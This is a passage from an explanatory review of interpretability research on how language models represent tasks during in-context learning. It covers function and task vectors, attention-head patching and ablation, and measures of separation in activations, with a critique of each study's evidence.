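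If function vectors represent tasks in a systematic way, it should be possible to combine them. The researchers used tasks on lists, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". To get the capital of the last country, they computed

> Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

In GPT-J, the combined vector worked best for capitals, where it was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector taken from demonstrations of the task itself and 32% for the ten-shot prompt. For the antonym of the last word, the combined vector reached 7% and the prompt 25%, and for its French translation, 6% and 45%. For both past tenses and plurals, the combined vector reached 29%, while the prompt reached about 90%. The researchers suggest that combination works where picking a word and transforming it use separate mechanisms, but they do not show why that would hold for capitals and not for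 plurals.

### Sufficient and necessary

A successful transfer shows that the vector is sufficient, under that intervention, to start the task. The later layers still have to retrieve the answer, such as "dirty", from the model's weights, because the vector does not contain it.

As with patching a single head, transfer does not show that the vector is necessary. It also does not show that the model uses such a vector in an ordinary run. Later layers may be able to use a compact vector even if they normally collect the same information piece by piece from the demonstrations.

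Patching may also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. A function vector is a sum of averages, so there may be no single prompt that produces it. In an ordinary run, the model adds the vector's parts at different layers, but the researchers add them all at one layer. Hendel's vector comes from a real run, but that run had a different query and a much longer prompt. The model's response to such a state could show what its later layers can do without showing what they usually do.

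In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in ordinary few-shot runs to test whether they were necessary. They compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. To find function-vector heads, they measured each head's average indirect effect on 26 tasks. They then disabled 1% to 20% of the heads by fixing each one's output at its average over many tasks, and measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 other tasks.

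Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in seven models none did. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

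This weakens the case for induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova found that performance drops without them, but the drop may be due to heads that also act as function-vector heads. The older claim by Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), was about a different ability, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on that measure in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as model size increased.

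During the training of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads cannot explain the first improvement. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed later, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that induction helps models develop the function-vector mechanism.

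The transfer and removal results together make a good case that these heads help the model perform tasks in ordinary few-shot runs. The removal results do not quite establish that the function vector is what matters, because fixing a head's output at its average over many tasks removes both the information about the current task and anything the head computes for the particular query. A narrower test would fix each head's output at its average for the current task. If accuracy held up, the part of the heads' output that stays the same across prompts would be enough for them to play their role in the task.

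### One task, two prompts

People also give a model a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". If a function vector represents the task itself, an instruction should produce much the same vector as a set of demonstrations.

To test this, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* A large Llama model wrote the instructions for 50 tasks. The researchers replaced the corrupted demonstrations with texts of similar length and probability that did not describe the task, then ranked the heads as before. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from below 20% to above 50%.

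The two kinds of prompt mostly led to different heads. Their top 20 heads had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. Even four is more than chance would produce, since the 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which the researchers take as evidence that the vectors carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from making a larger change to the activations. Doubling a vector also raises the question of whether patched states are realistic, because no prompt makes the heads produce twice their average output.

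A model can learn to use an instruction vector before it learns to produce a good one. Vectors from models trained to follow instructions worked almost as well in three of the corresponding base models, which lacked that training. Evidently, a base model's later layers can respond to such a vector even if its earlier layers seldom build a good one from an instruction.

Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out a common representation that their method misses. The ranking picks out heads with large individual effects, but the effects of instructions were spread more thinly over many heads.

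### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

The tasks in the 2023 studies were simple, and most of them applied one operation to every query. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector works like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted mixture of the real ones. They derive this for simplified transformers that learn linear maps y = Wx, where x and y are vectors. If the mixture has input x* and output y*, the one-step gradient-descent prediction given earlier reduces, up to a constant, to

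> y* (x* · x)

The bracket is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of y*. Such a map W has rank one and cannot swap two vectors x and y unless they are equal or opposite. Swapping requires Wx = y and Wy = x. Both outputs are multiples of y*, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice then gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

The researchers tested this on tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the task vector scored 0.91 for lowercase to uppercase and 0.99 for the reverse, but only 0.55 when the task required both. About half the time, it led to the right letter in the wrong case. The few-shot prompt scored 1.00 on the combined task. For switching between a verb's present tense and its "-ing" form, the vector scored 0.41 and the prompt 0.80. The comparison is less clear on other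 two-way tasks because the prompt also did badly, scoring 0.54 on the English and French task.

The pattern fits the prediction, but the theory, taken literally, also rules out tasks that task vectors can do. A rank-one map cannot send France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo unless the vectors for the two cities are multiples of each other, yet task vectors handle capitals well. In a real model, the weights store the mapping from countries to capitals, and the vector only has to start it. A simpler reading is that one vector can start one operation but cannot make the model choose between two based on the query. For instance, if a researcher takes the vector from a prompt that ends in a lowercase letter, the final arrow may already hold "give the uppercase letter" rather than the rule for both cases.

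Antonyms are a useful test because they also work in both directions. The task vector scored 0.73 on them, not far below the prompt's 0.83. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case in which y = −x, which is doubtful because words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors. "Give the opposite" is the same operation whichever word comes first, which would explain the result without assuming anything about the geometry of words.

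One proposed remedy for the limit on rank is to insert several vectors, one at each arrow, into a prompt that also has demonstrations. In a 13-billion-parameter model with four demonstrations, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5%, a smaller gain than one would expect if the limit on rank were the main obstacle.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, change the form of the intervention. An attention head's output is a weighted average over earlier tokens. Let w be the share of attention that falls outside the demonstrations, u′ the output the head would give if it could attend only to those other tokens, and b the contribution of the demonstrations. Then the head's actual output is

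> u = w u′ + b

If the demonstrations take 70% of the attention, the head's response to everything else shrinks to 30%. Adding a fixed vector can imitate b but not this shrinkage. A task operator stores w and b for every head, averaged over a set of other queries, and applies both when the model runs without demonstrations. The equation itself is just arithmetic and holds for any attention pattern. The empirical finding is that the averaged values work on new queries, as these accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show:

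| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | 8-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Reverse a sequence | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Remove duplicates | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

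The comparison tests more than the difference between adding a vector and rescaling an output, because the operator also acts in every layer and at many more token positions. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, restricting it to the fixed tokens of the prompt template cut accuracy on reversal from 39.1% to 7.8%, but left translation unchanged at 67.2%. At those template positions, accuracy on the five non-reasoning tasks fell to zero with either scaling alone or adding alone. Adding a vector can still work in the same model, since a function vector reached 94.5% on uppercase. The operator is good evidence that averaged effects of demonstrations can replace the demonstrations. But because Xiong and colleagues replay those effects almost everywhere, their experiments are much less informative than the 2023 ones about where the task is.

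*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) concludes that a vector can stand in for demonstrations of a productive rule, but not of arbitrary pairings that a model has to memorise. Jhingran trained a small network to compute the vector from the query's activation and a summary of the demonstrations' activations, and added it halfway through GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2 model, the vector scored 0.84 on turning verbs into their "-ing" form, compared with 0.89 for the ten-shot prompt. On turning past tenses back into the present, it scored 0.85 and the prompt only 0.13. On antonyms, it scored 0.35 and the prompt 0.80.

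Antonym results from other models count against this general conclusion. Hendel's task vectors scored between 0.68 and 0.76 on antonyms in all seven models tested, and Dong's scored 0.73. In Jhingran's experiments, task vectors extracted in the usual way scored at most 0.10 on every task, including verb forms that transferred well in the larger models, so the difficulty may lie with GPT-2 or with his extraction method. The trained network is also weaker evidence about ordinary runs, because training can find vectors that the model would never compute from a prompt. It scored close to zero on tasks absent from its training, which suggests that it learned to select among familiar tasks. GPT-2 scored 0.80 on antonyms after ten demonstrations of other pairs, so it must already have known most of them. This counts against Jhingran's explanation that the antonym vectors failed because a vector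 cannot supply a lookup table the model lacks.

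## Does clearer separation in the activations mean better answers?

Task vectors work much better for some tasks than for others, possibly because a model represents some tasks more clearly than others. If so, how well a model's activations separate a task from similar ones should predict how well the model performs that task.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found this pattern in several models. They measured how well activations distinguish between tasks, such as finding a noun and finding a verb. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, instead measured how well activations distinguish between the possible answers to one task, such as "joy" and "anger". They found that accuracy could range from below 0.1 to about 0.6 while this separation barely changed.

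### Telling tasks apart

Han and colleagues built two sets of six tasks. In the word tasks, the model sees a sentence and must give its first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the arithmetic tasks, it sees two five-digit binary numbers and must apply one of six logical operators to each pair of digits. For example, the answer for 11010 and 10011 is 10010 under AND and 01001 under XOR. Only the demonstrations show which task applies. Each set also includes a null task with random answers, which shows what the activations look like when there is no rule.

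The tasks in a set share the same kind of input. This removes one of the confounds in the earlier work on task vectors, where all the prompts about capitals contained country names.

The researchers call their measure task decodability and compute it in four steps:

1. Run 100 prompts for each task, and save the activation at the last token before the answer, from one layer.
2. Take one of these activations and find the ten others that lie closest to it, whatever their task.
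3. Predict that the activation belongs to the most common task among those ten.
4. Repeat this for every activation. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of an AND prompt are six AND prompts, three NOR prompts and one null prompt. The prediction is correct, and it counts as much as if all ten had been AND prompts. Random guessing would score about 0.15. The researchers computed the score at every layer and kept the layer with the highest score. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this was layer 15 for the word tasks and layer 13 for arithmetic.

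Like RSA, this method requires no fitting but can miss a signal confined to a few directions. The score also depends on which tasks the researcher includes. For example, AND prompts would be easy to tell from translation prompts even if the model confused AND with NOR. Han and colleagues warn that the score means little unless the tasks are similar enough to be confused.

With ten demonstrations, Llama-3.1 8B's activations formed distinct clusters for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns, but the activations for XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions still overlapped with those for the null task. Tasks with higher scores tended to have higher accuracy, and more demonstrations tended to raise both. The researchers found the same positive relation between score and accuracy in Llama-3.1 70B and in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They also tested OLMo-7B at different stages of its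 training, and its score and accuracy gradually rose together.

As in the study by Yousefi and colleagues, extra demonstrations or extra training could raise the score and the accuracy independently of each other. Comparing different tasks avoids this problem, but the arithmetic tasks have another confound. If the input digits are random, AND and NOR produce a 1 a quarter of the time, OR and NAND three quarters of the time, and XOR and XNOR half of the time, like the null task. An activation that depended only on the share of 1s in the demonstrated answers would therefore put XOR and XNOR with the null task, which is where the researchers found them. This can't be the whole explanation of a high score, because the share of 1s doesn't distinguish AND from NOR. Null tasks with different shares of 1s would show how much of the separation is explained by that share.

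### Changing the separation

The researchers also replaced the activation at the best layer with an average, taken either from prompts for the correct task or from null prompts. For tasks with clear clusters, such as nouns and AND, the correct average raised accuracy by up to about 14% and the null average lowered it by up to about 15%. For tasks that overlapped with the null task, the changes were only about 2% and 6%.

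This is good evidence that the model uses the information at that position. The contrast between the two groups of tasks adds less evidence. If the average for XOR lies close to the null average, replacing one with the other can't have much effect, and if the model rarely solves XOR problems, its accuracy on them can't fall much.

The link between separation and use is clearer in a small transformer that the researchers trained on regression problems. Each problem used only four of the 16 input coordinates, and there were four possible sets of coordinates. A model that knows which set applies can solve a problem from about four demonstrations, while one that doesn't may need 16. At one stage of training, activations for one set had separated from the rest, while those for the other three still overlapped. Patching in the average activations for a different set then raised the error if the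 two sets were in different clusters, but had little effect if both were among the three that overlapped. By the end of training, all four had separated, and patching in the wrong average always raised the error.

In the large model, Han and colleagues tried to change the separation itself by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. They fine-tuned either the first ten layers or the last ten. They also tried naming the task in the prompt, for example with the instruction to find the first noun. These are the average results for Llama-3.1 8B with four demonstrations:

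| | Word tasks: decodability | Word tasks: accuracy | Arithmetic: decodability | Arithmetic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers helped much more than fine-tuning the late ones, although people who fine-tune only part of a model usually choose the last layers. The researchers take this as evidence that a clearer representation of the task causes better answers. But fine-tuning the early layers can also improve other representations that every later layer uses, such as those of digits or parts of speech.

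The last row of the table suggests that these other improvements matter a lot. Naming the task raised decodability slightly more than early fine-tuning did, but accuracy rose far less. If accuracy rose in proportion to decodability, naming the task would have produced accuracies of about 36% and 55%, close to the actual results. Early fine-tuning would have produced about 36% and 52%, far below the actual 69% and 90%. The comparison is rough because the names themselves may make the prompts easier to tell apart. The researchers also make this point, noting that the score for arithmetic was already high in the first layers.

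The late fine-tuning results also count against a simple causal link between separation and accuracy. The researchers measured decodability at layers 13 and 15, before any of the layers they had altered, so it could not change. Accuracy on arithmetic still rose from 26% to 66%, which shows that a model can improve a great deal without separating the tasks more clearly in its middle layers.

The model also answered correctly more often (66%) than the nearest-neighbour method identified the operator (43%). Mistaking one operator for another can still give the right answer, but too rarely to explain the gap. This happens for at most about 24% of random inputs, when OR is confused with XOR. The later layers must therefore pick up differences that the method misses, or get more information from the demonstrations.

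### Telling answers apart

Kirsanov and colleagues studied classification tasks in which the model chooses one of five labels for a sentence. They grouped the model's activations for the test sentences by correct label. Neuroscientists call each such group a manifold, and the researchers used a neuroscience measure called manifold capacity to quantify how easily a classifier could separate the groups.

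Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions are enough to separate the activations for different labels. Testing only whether some boundary separates them would not be informative, because the main experiments used 500 test sentences and Llama-3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, enough for a classifier to fit almost any labels.

The researchers project the points onto D randomly chosen dimensions and pick one label. They then check whether a flat boundary through the origin can put every sentence with that label on one side and every other sentence on the other. After many repetitions, they know how often this works for each value of D. The success rate rises from 0 to 1 as D increases, and D* is the value at which it rises most steeply. With P labels, the capacity is

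> α = P / D*

If five labels need about 50 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1. If a better prompt reduces this to 25 dimensions, the capacity doubles to 0.2.

Capacity depends partly on the size and shape of the clouds. The researchers define a cloud's radius as the greatest distance between any two of its points (normally called the diameter). They measure its dimension with the participation ratio,

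> PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the cloud's i-th principal axis. If the variance is equal along two axes and zero along the others, the ratio is 2. If all the variance lies along one axis, it is 1.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how these measures relate to separation. Four joyful sentences lie one unit from the point (0, −0.75), one to its left, one to its right, one above and one below. Four angry sentences form the same pattern around (0, 0.75). Each cloud has a radius of 2 and a dimension of 2. The clouds overlap, so no straight line can separate them. Suppose a different prompt makes each cloud a tenth as tall. The radius is still 2, but the dimension falls to 1.02, and the horizontal axis now separates the clouds.

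If the centres had been side by side, at (−0.75, 0) and (0.75, 0), the same flattening would not have separated the clouds. Capacity therefore also depends on how the clouds lie relative to one another. The researchers describe this with two correlations, one between the axes of different clouds and one between each cloud's axes and its centre.

### What demonstrations do to the answer classes

For their main data set, Kirsanov and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write sentences that each have three labels. The sentiment is joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. The topic is entertainment, politics, health, sports or technology. The intent is idiomatic, metaphorical, literal, sarcastic or humorous. For example, a plain statement of worry about a blood test is labeled fear, health and literal. The researchers kept 1,000 sentences, half for demonstrations and half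 for testing, with 100 test sentences for each label. They repeated the single-task experiments on two public data sets and with Gemma-2 2B.

They compared three kinds of prompt. One lists the five categories in an instruction, one gives 1 to 40 demonstrations without an instruction, and a baseline gives only the sentence and the word "Category". For each kind, they took the average activation over the tokens of the test sentence, which are the same in every prompt, and the activation at the last token.

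At the sentence's own tokens, demonstrations made the five sentiments easier to separate in the early and middle layers, while the instruction had little effect. The resulting geometry was much the same whether the demonstrations' labels were correct, arbitrary letters, or consistently swapped, such as "Anger" for every joyful sentence. The researchers conclude that the clearer separation comes mainly from seeing example sentences, whatever their labels.

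Another of their experiments suggests that the labels do matter somewhat. Demonstrations of a different task, such as classifying topics, also helped to separate the sentiments, but less than demonstrations of the sentiment task did. The example sentences came from the same pool, so the labels probably caused the difference. Letters and swapped names still group the sentences by sentiment, while topic labels group them by topic. The model may therefore respond to how the labels group the sentences, even if the label names make little difference.

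At the last token, the instruction increased capacity from about layer 8 onwards, and demonstrations increased it further, even when there were very few of them. With so few demonstrations, however, accuracy was lower than with the instruction. It was higher only with more than five.

The task had a clearer effect here. Demonstrations of the sentiment task made the sentiments easier to separate from layer 12 to the end. Demonstrations of the other tasks also made them easier to separate in earlier layers, but adding more of these demonstrations made the sentiments harder to separate in later layers. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that as the model prepares its answer, it discards distinctions that are not needed for the current task. The change came from how each cloud's axes lay relative to its centre, not from the dimension of the clouds, which fell in both cases.

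### The same separation with different accuracy

With five demonstrations in the prompt, the model's accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which sentences the researchers happened to draw, but capacity at the last layer barely changed. Even in the worst runs, capacity there was well above its value for the instruction, and it changed across the layers in nearly the same way as in the best runs.

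The researchers conclude that the bad prompts leave the representation intact and that the problem is the readout. To choose a word, the model takes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for each word in its vocabulary and picks the word with the largest result. Capacity describes the best boundary a researcher could draw knowing the labels. But the model has to use its existing word vectors, which may not line up with that boundary.

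For instance, suppose that joyful sentences produce the activation (2, 1) and angry ones (2, −1). The vector for "Joy" is (0, 1), the vector for "Anger" is (0, −1) and the vector for "The" is (1, 0). A joyful sentence then scores 1 for "Joy", −1 for "Anger" and 2 for "The", so the model answers "The". It gives the same answer for an angry sentence, so its accuracy is zero even though the two classes are perfectly separate. If better demonstrations move the activations to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), the model gets both answers right, although the distance between the classes is still 2.

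Something like this may have happened in the worst runs, because the researchers compared the correct label with every other word in the vocabulary. A model that always answered "Joy" would be right one time in five, so for accuracy to fall below 0.1, the model must have often used words outside the five labels, such as "happiness" for "joy", or systematically mixed up the labels. If it used other words, it may have recognised the sentiment and missed only the required wording. The researchers could have told these cases apart by rescoring the same outputs with only the five labels as options.

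They did not measure alignment directly, but inferred that it was poor from high capacity and low accuracy. They propose next comparing the model's own readout with a classifier trained on the same activations. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for the explanation. It shows mathematically that separability and alignment together determine accuracy in classification tasks. In its experiments, answer classes separated in early layers and lined up with the vectors for the label words in later layers. Demonstrations improved accuracy mostly by improving alignment. But the experiments compared prompts with and without demonstrations, so they do not show that alignment also explains the difference between good and bad demonstrations.

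Kirsanov and colleagues explain the results for swapped labels in the same way. When the demonstrations used "Anger" for joyful sentences, the model did badly whether the researchers scored its answers against the swapped labels or the original ones. Capacity at the last token was about the same as with correct labels, so they again describe the representation as intact.

This conclusion is too strong, because capacity depends only on which sentences are grouped together, and renaming the groups doesn't change that. Capacity would be the same whether or not the model had learned that joyful sentences should now be labelled "Anger". The demonstrations teach this new pairing, so the model may have failed to represent the task, which is the kind of failure Han's group set out to measure. One could test this by treating the normal and swapped labellings as two tasks and computing task decodability.

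### Why the two studies differ

To classify a sentence correctly, a model has to work out the task, recognise the sentence's class, and produce the right word. A measure of one step will predict accuracy when that step limits the model's performance. Han and colleagues varied the task, the number of demonstrations and the stage of training, all of which can affect whether the model works out the task. In their comparison with five demonstrations, Kirsanov and colleagues kept the task and the number of demonstrations fixed. The model could apparently recognise the sentiments in all of these runs, so capacity would not be expected to change much. When they increased the number of demonstrations instead, capacity and accuracy generally rose together, much as task decodability and accuracy did in Han and colleagues' study.

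Although the studies' main conclusions differ, both scores measure what a researcher could read from an activation, not what the model's later layers do with it. This is why fine-tuning the later layers could improve accuracy in Han's experiment without changing decodability, and why naming the task gave nearly perfect decodability on the word tasks but only 34% accuracy.

A model may also not need to separate tasks it can solve the same way. Han and colleagues trained another small transformer on several kinds of regression, and it learned linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression (which fits a line with a bend). In the main text, they report that the activations for the different kinds overlapped heavily despite good performance, probably because one procedure works for all of them. But in the appendix, they describe the same figure as showing clearly separate clusters, so this result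 needs checking.

Separation also changes from layer to layer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expression*, measured how widely prompts for the same task spread out, relative to the distance between tasks. For two tasks t and u, with average activations mₜ and mᵤ and variances vₜ and vᵤ around them, their measure is

> (vₜ + vᵤ) / (2 ‖mₜ − mᵤ‖²)

and they add this up over all pairs of tasks. Lower values mean tighter and more distinct clusters. In tasks on letters and lists, the value fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones, and this happened in several families of models. It was lowest at about the layer where task vectors worked best. The later rise does not mean that the model loses track of the task, because prompts for one task need different answers and their activations have to spread out before the model can give them. More demonstrations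 made the clusters tighter, and wrong demonstrations made them looser. With up to 40% wrong demonstrations, the clusters stayed distinct and accuracy hardly fell. In a model with random weights, the value was flat across layers, so the pattern is a product of training.

### Prompting and training compared

If accuracy depends so much on the readout, a method that trains the model towards the right words should be able to improve accuracy without changing separation much. Kirsanov and colleagues tested one such method, the soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. They adjusted these vectors by gradient descent until the model gave the right answers, and left the model's weights unchanged. They tried soft prompts of one to 20 vectors and found that length made no significant difference.

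Soft prompts consistently led to higher accuracy than demonstrations but lower capacity at the last token. They had little effect on the early and middle layers, where demonstrations had made the sentence's tokens easier to classify. They acted mainly in the later layers, where they sharply reduced the separation of classes that the current task did not need. The researchers attribute the soft prompts' success mostly to better alignment with the readout. The comparison is unequal because training a soft prompt uses all 500 training sentences many times, while the longest ordinary prompt contains 40.

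Fine-tuning also seems to act mainly on later layers. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) divides a model's processing of exam-style questions into two phases, before and after a change in geometry in the middle layers. Few-shot prompts mainly affected the first phase and fine-tuning the second. This does not contradict Han's finding that early layers are better to fine-tune, because Han and his colleagues chose which layers could change.

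*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the same examples. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and a straight line divided the pairs into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". Llama-3 8B received the examples either in its prompt or as training data. With 200 examples per class, accuracy was similar, but RSA showed very different activations at the last token. After fine-tuning, the activations for the two classes pointed in opposite directions from the middle layers onwards, and differences within each class largely disappeared. With prompting, the activations still reflected the individual inputs. Fine-tuning thus separated the classes much more sharply and made the model more confident, without a matching gain in accuracy. The two methods also led to different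 errors. With prompting, the model was more inclined to sort pairs by which number was larger, and when the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it gave every query the same label. The researchers suggest that the difference in activations may explain these errors, but they describe their evidence as correlational.

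## Attention heads chosen by similarity and heads chosen by effect

To find the attention heads that represent antonyms, a researcher can look for heads whose outputs are similar across all antonym prompts, or for heads that make the model answer with an antonym. Opiełka and colleagues did both for every head in four models and mostly found different heads. They conclude on their poster that language models have abstract representations of relations such as "antonym", but that these representations do not drive in-context learning.

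### Two scores for each head

The four models are the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. For each of the seven relations, the researchers wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats, which makes 21 sets of prompts. The formats are open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The open-ended prompts have five demonstrations and the multiple-choice prompts have three. Each multiple-choice question lists the right answer and three answers to other questions about the same relation, and the model has to give the letter of the right answer.

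The first score is the average indirect effect (AIE) that Todd and colleagues used to build function vectors, except that it covers all three formats instead of only open-ended English.

The second score uses RSA to measure how well a head's outputs at the last token match the hypothesis that prompts with the same relation are similar, whatever their format. A head that groups all the multiple-choice prompts together scores low. A high-scoring head has to produce more similar outputs for an open-ended antonym prompt and a multiple-choice one than for two open-ended prompts with different relations.

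The researchers build function vectors from the K heads with the highest AIE. They call the corresponding sum for the K heads with the highest RSA scores a concept vector. The two rankings have few heads in common:

| Model | Shared heads in top 5 | In top 20 | In top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
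| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The last column gives the value expected by chance, which is 100 × 100 divided by the number of heads in the model. All four models exceed it by a factor of at least about three. The heads at the very top differ, but a head that ranks fairly high on one score is more likely than average to rank fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they compared function-vector heads with induction heads.

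The two scores, averaged over the heads in each layer, are high in similar layers, so the difference is not one of depth. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, had already compared a patching ranking based on English antonyms alone with one that added French and multiple-choice antonyms. The two lists of 100 heads overlapped by 89%, so the difference also doesn't come from patching with too narrow a set of prompts.

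### Grouping by format and grouping by relation

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors group by prompt format. Vectors from the same format have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts cover all seven relations. Function vectors for the same relation are nearly at right angles when one comes from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. Concept vectors group by relation, although some grouping by format remains, with an average similarity of 0.55.

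The way the researchers chose the heads guarantees some of this contrast. They built the concept vectors from heads whose outputs grouped by relation across formats, and then reported the same grouping in the vectors. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this as circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which a researcher selects part of the data by a criterion that favours the result. The size of the contrast is therefore hard to interpret. A fairer test would use four of the relations to choose the heads and measure their invariance on the other three.

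However, selecting heads by similarity cannot produce strong invariance where none exists. In their earlier paper, Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that represent "previous" and "next" across tasks such as naming the day after Monday and finding the letter after an asterisk. The best head scored 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the best head on antonyms, categories and translation. The highest possible scores in the two designs are similar, at about 0.87 and 0.82, so they don't explain the difference.

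Function vectors still clustered by format when the researchers added multiple-choice prompts in which the model has to write the chosen word instead of its letter. This ruled out the possibility that they clustered only because the original multiple-choice prompts call for a letter and the other prompts call for a word.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that matter in every format. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads were among the top ten for each of the three formats. Their outputs for multiple-choice prompts clustered by relation, but were again nearly at right angles to their outputs for open-ended prompts. The researchers infer that these heads represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that no shared representation of "antonym" is linearly accessible in them. They argue that cosine similarity would have detected one.

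That inference does not hold, because a large difference in format can hide a smaller component that the formats share. Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector encode the format and the last two encode the relation:

| | Antonym | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
| Multiple choice | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 1) |

The two open-ended vectors have a cosine similarity of 9/10, close to what the researchers measured within a format, while the two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 1/10. Yet the third coordinate is 1 for both antonym vectors and 0 for both translation vectors, so a linear probe trained on one format could identify the relation perfectly in the other. Subtracting each format's average vector would also reveal the shared part, because both antonym vectors would become (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5). Running either check on the real function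 vectors would show whether they contain such a component.

The researchers' own patching results suggest that they do. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, they took a head's average output from intact prompts in one format and inserted it into corrupted prompts in another:

| Source of the output | Corrupted prompt | Largest AIE of any head | Function-vector heads in top 5 | Concept-vector heads in top 5 |
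|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

An output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open-ended English question by 0.23, so later layers can use something in that output despite the change of format. The effects from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts are so small that the ranking of heads means much less.

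Similarity also predicted transfer poorly in a larger comparison. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". He took a vector from prompts in one template and added it to prompts in another. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a different template lowered accuracy by less than 0.10 for plurals, antonyms and past tenses. Across six models, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer than the task alone did. The experiment provides little evidence about multiple choice, since no template offered answer options. Every template also named the task, so the vector did not have to supply the relation by itself.

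Comparing demonstrations with instructions provides independent evidence that function vectors depend on how a prompt presents the task. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs from the other kind. These vectors worked less well than ordinary function vectors, but heads chosen with instructions still worked fairly well on demonstrations. The outputs of heads chosen with both kinds of prompt were also more similar in later layers. So the dependence seems to be partial, and stronger in some heads than in others.

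### Steering between two tasks

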